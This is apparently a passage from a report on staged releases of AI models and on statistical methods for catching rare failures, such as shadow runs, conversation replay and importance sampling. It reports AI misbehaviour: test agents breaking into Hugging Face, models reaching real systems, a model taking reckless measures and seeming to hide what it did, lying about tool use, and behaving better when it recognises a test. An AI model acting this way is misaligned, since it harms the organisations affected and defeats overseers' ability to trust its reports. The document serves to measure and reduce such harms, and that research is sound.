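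Harm caused by the model may be far rarer than signs of suicidal planning. Suppose the model makes matters seriously worse for one in 100 users who show these signs. A 10,000-user stage would then have an 86 percent chance of passing a week without such a case, while a release to 800 million users would cause about 12,000 a week. A stage of 200,000 users would probably have at least one case in a week, but the developer would still have to recognise it among about 300 people who showed the same signs. Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on difficult examples before release.

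### The restricted releases of 2026

The first partners to receive Claude Mythos Preview included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, so Anthropic chose organisations whose software much of the internet depends on. On 2 June it announced that about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, would get access if they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

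The restricted stage revealed a lot about the model's abilities. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. In a separate search of open-source projects, reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They judged 91 percent to be real and 62 percent to be as serious as the model had estimated. Developers were slow to make repairs and had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. These figures don't measure how often use of the model led to harm.

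Neither of these updates set a level of harm at which Anthropic would halt the project. Anthropic made general release conditional on developing much stronger safeguards, but published no test of when they would be strong enough. On 2 June it said it had yet to develop them. A week later, and nine weeks after the restricted stage began, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with queries on some dangerous topics sent to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company made these safeguards deliberately broad, so they also caught some harmless requests. This breadth may have allowed it to release the model so soon, but outsiders had no criterion for checking the decision. In the system card, the technical report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also noted that its published safety policy had not required the restriction.

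Within days, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline to comply with a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using it. This ended the stage without any published count of harms. ABC News reported that the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models.

The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol was much shorter, at 13 days. OpenAI began it on 26 June at the government's request, with roughly 20 unnamed customers, and released the model to everyone on 9 July. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had cleared the release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was the first advanced US model to go through such a process.

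OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview would test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. The announcement did not specify how many failures would delay the release, and it already promised wider access within weeks. Even if none of the preview's 20 customers had a serious problem, the rate among similar customers could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. Each customer may have sent many requests, but requests from the same company are not independent.

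Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also open only to selected users in late October 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of model ability. Such an index does not measure how often a model harms its users.

### What vetted partners can and cannot reveal

Choosing trusted partners is a much better way to prevent misuse than choosing a small random sample. Suppose that 100 of a million eventual users would use a model for serious cyberattacks. A first stage with a random 1 percent of users would still have a 63 percent chance of including at least one attacker, and one may be enough to do enormous damage. If the developer instead vets 50 organisations and they keep the model secure, the chance of including an attacker is close to zero.

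An uneventful stage with vetted partners is weak evidence that a wider release will be safe from misuse, because the safeguards have not been tested against the people they are meant to stop. OpenAI tried to fill this gap by hiring outside experts to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards and by running automated attacks. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but not how many users will try to exploit them.

A release to partners also provides little data on harms to ordinary users. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview only for defensive security work. An engineer scanning code will seldom ask the model about a divorce or a delusion, so even with many engineers, exposures to the harms that can arise in such conversations stay near zero. Anthropic wrote in the system card that tests of ordinary conversation were less relevant to such a limited release, but it published their results. Those tests became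 relevant nine weeks later, when a model of the same class was released to the public.

The safeguards on Fable 5 intervened in under 5 percent of sessions on average, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) still describes changes made in response to customer feedback about them. Partners doing security work could not have shown how often the safeguards would obstruct other users, because Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for these partners.

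Anthropic also kept the restricted version after the first stage. In August, it made Mythos 5 available to more security teams, and in late November it offered Mythos 5.2 to verified defenders in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026). These partners now have a separate product with fewer safeguards, so their experience is a poor guide to what ordinary users of Fable will encounter.

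### The costs of delaying a public release

Keeping a model from the public also has drawbacks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends against it unless the company also slows its AI development and its own use of new models. The essay mainly concerns the risk of an AI system taking power, either for itself or for a small group of people. A company would probably build such a system with help from an earlier model it used internally for AI research. By the time the company could release the dangerous system to the public, it might be too late to intervene.

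On this view, delaying only the public release does not address the most dangerous step, and it widens the gap between the company's models and everyone else's. The public has less time to understand what AI can do, outside researchers have to study weaker systems, and the company gains power relative to the rest of society. The essay holds that giving selected partners access provides few of the benefits of a public release. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

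But criminals can use a public model immediately. The essay accepts that once models could help cause a catastrophe, delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it considers that risk quite low for Mythos. Anthropic was more worried, and its figures on repairs give some support for a delay. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and by 22 May most of the flaws reported to open-source developers were still unpatched. If the model had been public in April, attackers could have searched the same software for flaws before its developers had time to fix them.

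This advantage shrinks as competitors catch up, as it did with GPT-2. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. By the end of the month, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can develop cyberattacks.

Another objection is that competitors can use a public model to speed up their own AI research, by automating some of the work or by training on the model's answers. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. It also concedes that delaying public release might be a useful first step towards slowing internal use.

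OpenAI made a more practical argument against delay in the system card for GPT-5.6. The company wrote that the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders. It warned that this opportunity might narrow as models improve at attacking. According to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to a preview in which experts look for weaknesses, but disliked the government choosing the customers.

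Delaying a public release helps most when the likely harm comes from a few attackers and when defenders can use the extra time. Delay does little to reduce sycophancy or harm to people in crisis, because a closed preview only postpones the discovery of those faults. Releasing the model to a small random sample of the public reveals more about these harms than a longer preview with partners. The developer can block the dangerous functions in the version this sample uses and give the full version only to vetted defenders.

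### Harm without any users

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before the public had used the models involved. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

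Counting users would give zero exposures in these cases. For an agent that can act on its own, one run of a task is a better unit. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a break-in, 1,200 independent runs would have a 70 percent chance of at least one. The runs in OpenAI's test were not independent because the agents exchanged messages, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. The damage also depends on what each agent can access. An agent with access to one important server may harm more people than a faulty chatbot with 10,000 users.

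Developers can therefore expand an agent's permissions in stages, as well as its audience. They can begin with a few runs that have no internet access or real passwords, check that the isolation works, and add permissions one at a time. Waiting between the first run and the next serves the same purpose as waiting between volunteers in a first drug trial.

The first stage takes place inside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to a model, to check that an early version of Mythos Preview would not damage internal systems. The model passed, but in testing and early internal use it occasionally took reckless measures to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide what they had done, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. If a model behaves this way once in 10,000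 tasks, a review of 1,000 tasks will probably miss it.

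## Finding rare failures without exposing more people

A developer can sometimes get more evidence about a new system without giving it to more people. It can run the system without sending anyone the answers, test dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, or learn more from the people who already use it.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new system answers real inputs as they arrive, but nobody receives its answers. The old system, or a person, continues to do the work. The developer can therefore test the new system on all of its traffic, which would be reckless in the first stage of a live rollout. If the developer receives 100,000 requests a day and the new system fails on one in 10,000, a one-day shadow run would produce about ten failures without harming anyone.

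Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants have a kidney blockage. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random infant with the condition than to a random infant without it. The AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The infants' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients.

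A shadow run can collect data only as fast as inputs arrive. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a shadow run at a children's hospital that took six months to cover 1,052 admissions. By the rule of three, a failure that never occurred in those admissions could still occur in 1 in 350 admissions.

Shadow runs also complement tests in an isolated environment, or sandbox. In the experiments of *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), sandbox tests missed every case in which an upgraded AI agent became unstable when it retried a task, because the fault depended on live timing. Shadow runs reliably revealed this fault. Sandbox tests were enough to detect another fault, in which the upgraded agent recovered less well from errors.

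A shadow run cannot reveal harms that depend on how people react to the answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial in which radiologists could not see the AI's output. This kept them from trusting it too readily, but it also meant nobody could measure that risk. With a chatbot, users reply to the old system's answers, so the developer sees individual answers from the new system but never a whole conversation with it. If the system can delete files or send messages, the developer has to block or simulate those actions.

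### Replaying past conversations

A developer can also test a model on stored inputs, before release and as fast as its computers allow. The developer cuts off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next answer.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replayed answers, and again in real use after release. The researchers settled their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the results. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

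| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed.

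The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, and engineers can partly fix these differences. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

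Replay also looks like ordinary use, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99 to 100 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5 percent of both real and replayed conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers had another model simulate the results of each action. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent once the simulator had a copy of the original code and similar aids.

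Outsiders can replay public conversations instead of private ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

A replay of a million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. It also leaves out new kinds of requests, such as those that a more capable model attracts. OpenAI's sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and people who do not let the company use their data, so a fault that mainly affects them could go undetected however large the sample.

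### Extrapolating from prompts that nearly fail

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability p, the chance that a given prompt produces a particular behaviour. A developer can estimate p by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or calculate the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence.

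The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, and has four steps.

1. Calculate p for each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of all the prompts scored at least as high as each one.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b. For many distributions, the theory predicts a line of this kind among the highest scores.
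4. For a release with n prompts, set the share to 1/n, find ψ on the line and convert it back to p.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. In the forecast, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase.

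| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, from 100 prompts to 90,000, 72 percent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value behind a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could be 1 in 100. Popular chatbots receive billions of requests,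 far more than these checks covered.

The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those in real use, but attackers adapt their prompts to the model. It also cannot reveal a failure with a separate cause, such as a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave. If no test prompt comes close to that phrase, the ten highest scores will not reflect the problem.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from a less safe version of it. They blend the two versions in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies, and extend the trend to the original model. This was as good as ordinary sampling at identifying the requests the original would occasionally comply with, and it used up to 30 times fewer answers. They tested it on only one small model, and the trend may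 be less regular in others.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, a developer tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. If a situation makes up a share p of real use and a share q of the test, each test case of that kind gets a weight of p/q. For a test of n cases,

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed cases) / n

Suppose one in 1,000 messages to a chatbot comes from a person in crisis. The chatbot mishandles 2 percent of these messages and no others, so the true failure rate is 2 in 100,000 messages. A random sample of 10,000 messages would have an 18 percent chance of containing a failure. If the developer instead makes half of the 10,000 test messages crisis messages, it should see about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by the share of crisis messages in real use divided by their share in the test, which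 is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.002/10,000, or 2 in 100,000, give or take about 20 percent. A random sample would need five million messages to be as precise.

The weights can mislead in two ways. First, the developer may be wrong about how common the situation is. If one message in 200 comes from a person in crisis, the true failure rate is 10 in 100,000, but the estimate is still 2. Adding more test messages would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

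Failures may also occur where the developer did not expect them. Suppose the chatbot also mishandles one in 10,000 ordinary messages, which raises the true rate to about 12 in 100,000. There is a 61 percent chance that the 5,000 ordinary messages in the test contain no failure, and then the estimate stays at 2 in 100,000. A single failure among them would have a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a crisis message, and would raise the estimate to 22 in 100,000. If the developer left ordinary messages out of the test, it would never find these failures.

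Engineers have used the method in simulations of self-driving cars, generating dangerous traffic more often than it occurs in reality, as in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022). *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) warns that the weights can become very unequal when a failure takes a long chain of steps, because the chain's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If a simulator makes each of 20 steps twice as likely, the chain has a weight of about one in a million.

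Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a language model's answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so one or two tries may not reveal a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests on a single try, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

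The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have, and an automated judge to identify harmful answers. A precise estimate for one request may also be of little use for predicting the risk from another. In one case, a seemingly harmless change of wording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. If near misses are 100 times as common as the harm and rise in proportion to it, a developer can detect an increase with far fewer users. Detecting a doubling of near misses from 1 in 100 takes about 1,820 people per group, compared with 185,000 for a harm that doubles from 1 in 10,000.

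Developers can also use near misses to estimate the probability of a failure they have never seen. Suppose an AI agent finds a locked file in 1 of 100 tasks, tries to bypass the lock in 1 of 50 of those cases, and does damage in 1 of 20 of those attempts. Multiplying these rates gives one damaging failure in 100,000 tasks. To estimate each rate, the developer can start 2,000 test runs from ordinary tasks, 2,000 from saved points where the agent has just found a locked file, and 2,000 from saved points where it has just tried to bypass the lock. These runs will produce about 20 locked files, 40 bypass attempts and 100 damaging failures. If all 6,000 runs started from ordinary tasks, there would be only a 6 percent chance of seeing even one damaging failure.

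*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of this technique called adaptive multilevel splitting. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a related technique to estimate, with as few as 200 tests, how often models write extremely long answers. But they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and caution that the results don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

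In real use, a user's worsening mood can be an early sign of trouble. OpenAI found that conversations where this happens are roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. Reviewers who read only those conversations would find about twice as many breaches for the same effort, but they would miss harms that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery. More generally, harms can occur without near misses, and tracking near misses would not help detect those harms in advance.

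### Learning more from each user

Earlier data about the same people can make a comparison more precise. Write Y for a user's outcome with the new system and X for the same measure before the rollout. In place of Y, the developer compares

Y − θ(X − average of X)

where θ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, this multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², and the number of users needed falls in proportion. For time spent in an app, ρ might be 0.7, which would halve the number.

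The gain is much smaller for rare harms. For the bill-paying assistant, suppose 1 percent of people miss a payment in an ordinary month, rising to 20 percent among those who missed one the month before. The correlation between months is then only 0.19, and using earlier data reduces the number of users the developer needs by less than 4 percent. Earlier data don't help with a harm that has never occurred before.

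Contacting users helps more, because it raises the share of cases that get recorded. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, learning of six cases in ten instead of one in ten cuts the number of users needed from 300,000 to 50,000. The comparison group should get the same questions, since people report more problems when asked. Follow-up will still miss people who do not answer, perhaps because of the harm itself, and people who do not realise that the system harmed them.

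Someone also has to judge whether each answer was right, and these judgements, called labels, are slow and expensive to collect. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. They propose first testing whether the patients or their data have changed, which often doesn't require labels, and then testing whether the model's accuracy has fallen more than is tolerable.

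To reduce the number of labels needed in the second test, a hospital can use a substitute outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. It can also ask doctors to label only the most informative cases. Dolin and colleagues do not measure how many labels this saves, and they cover models that make predictions, not chatbots.

Reviewing a small sample of conversations can confirm that there is a problem, but a much larger sample is needed to show that an automated screen has not missed a bigger one. Suppose a screen flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers read 500 of those and 500 of the rest. If they find 100 failures among the flagged conversations they read, the flagged group probably contains about 200. If most failures are in that group, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about two. But even if the reviewers find no failures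 among the 500 unflagged conversations, up to 0.6 percent of all 99,000 unflagged conversations, or nearly 600, could be failures.

Substitutes can also become less accurate over time. Dolin and colleagues list gradual declines in a model's performance, especially within one group of patients, as an unsolved problem.

### What only real use reveals

A shadow run doesn't show how an AI's answers change what people do. A doctor who sees the answer may overrule a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as preparation for randomised trials that measure patient outcomes.

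Some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, may also take weeks to build up. Replay tests one answer at a time, and its forecast for emotional reliance on GPT-5.4 was only a third of the rate in real use. The short format may not be the reason, since simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. But a few simulated turns can't reproduce weeks of use, so harms that build up this slowly can only be observed in people who use the system that long.

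OpenAI paused internal use of a model that could work for hours or days after a series of incidents, then built tests from the failures it had seen. It now argues that tests should last as long as the tasks in real use.

Other harms appear only when many people use a system at once. Suppose the bill-paying assistant pays every bill in the last minute before it is due. This works with 1,000 users, but with a million, the payments overload the bank's computers, and people without the assistant miss their payments too. A randomised comparison of individuals would then find no difference between the groups, because the fault harms both. The developer could instead give the assistant to everyone at some banks and nobody at others. But each bank then counts as one observation of this harm, so a test at 20 banks gives only 20, however many customers they have.
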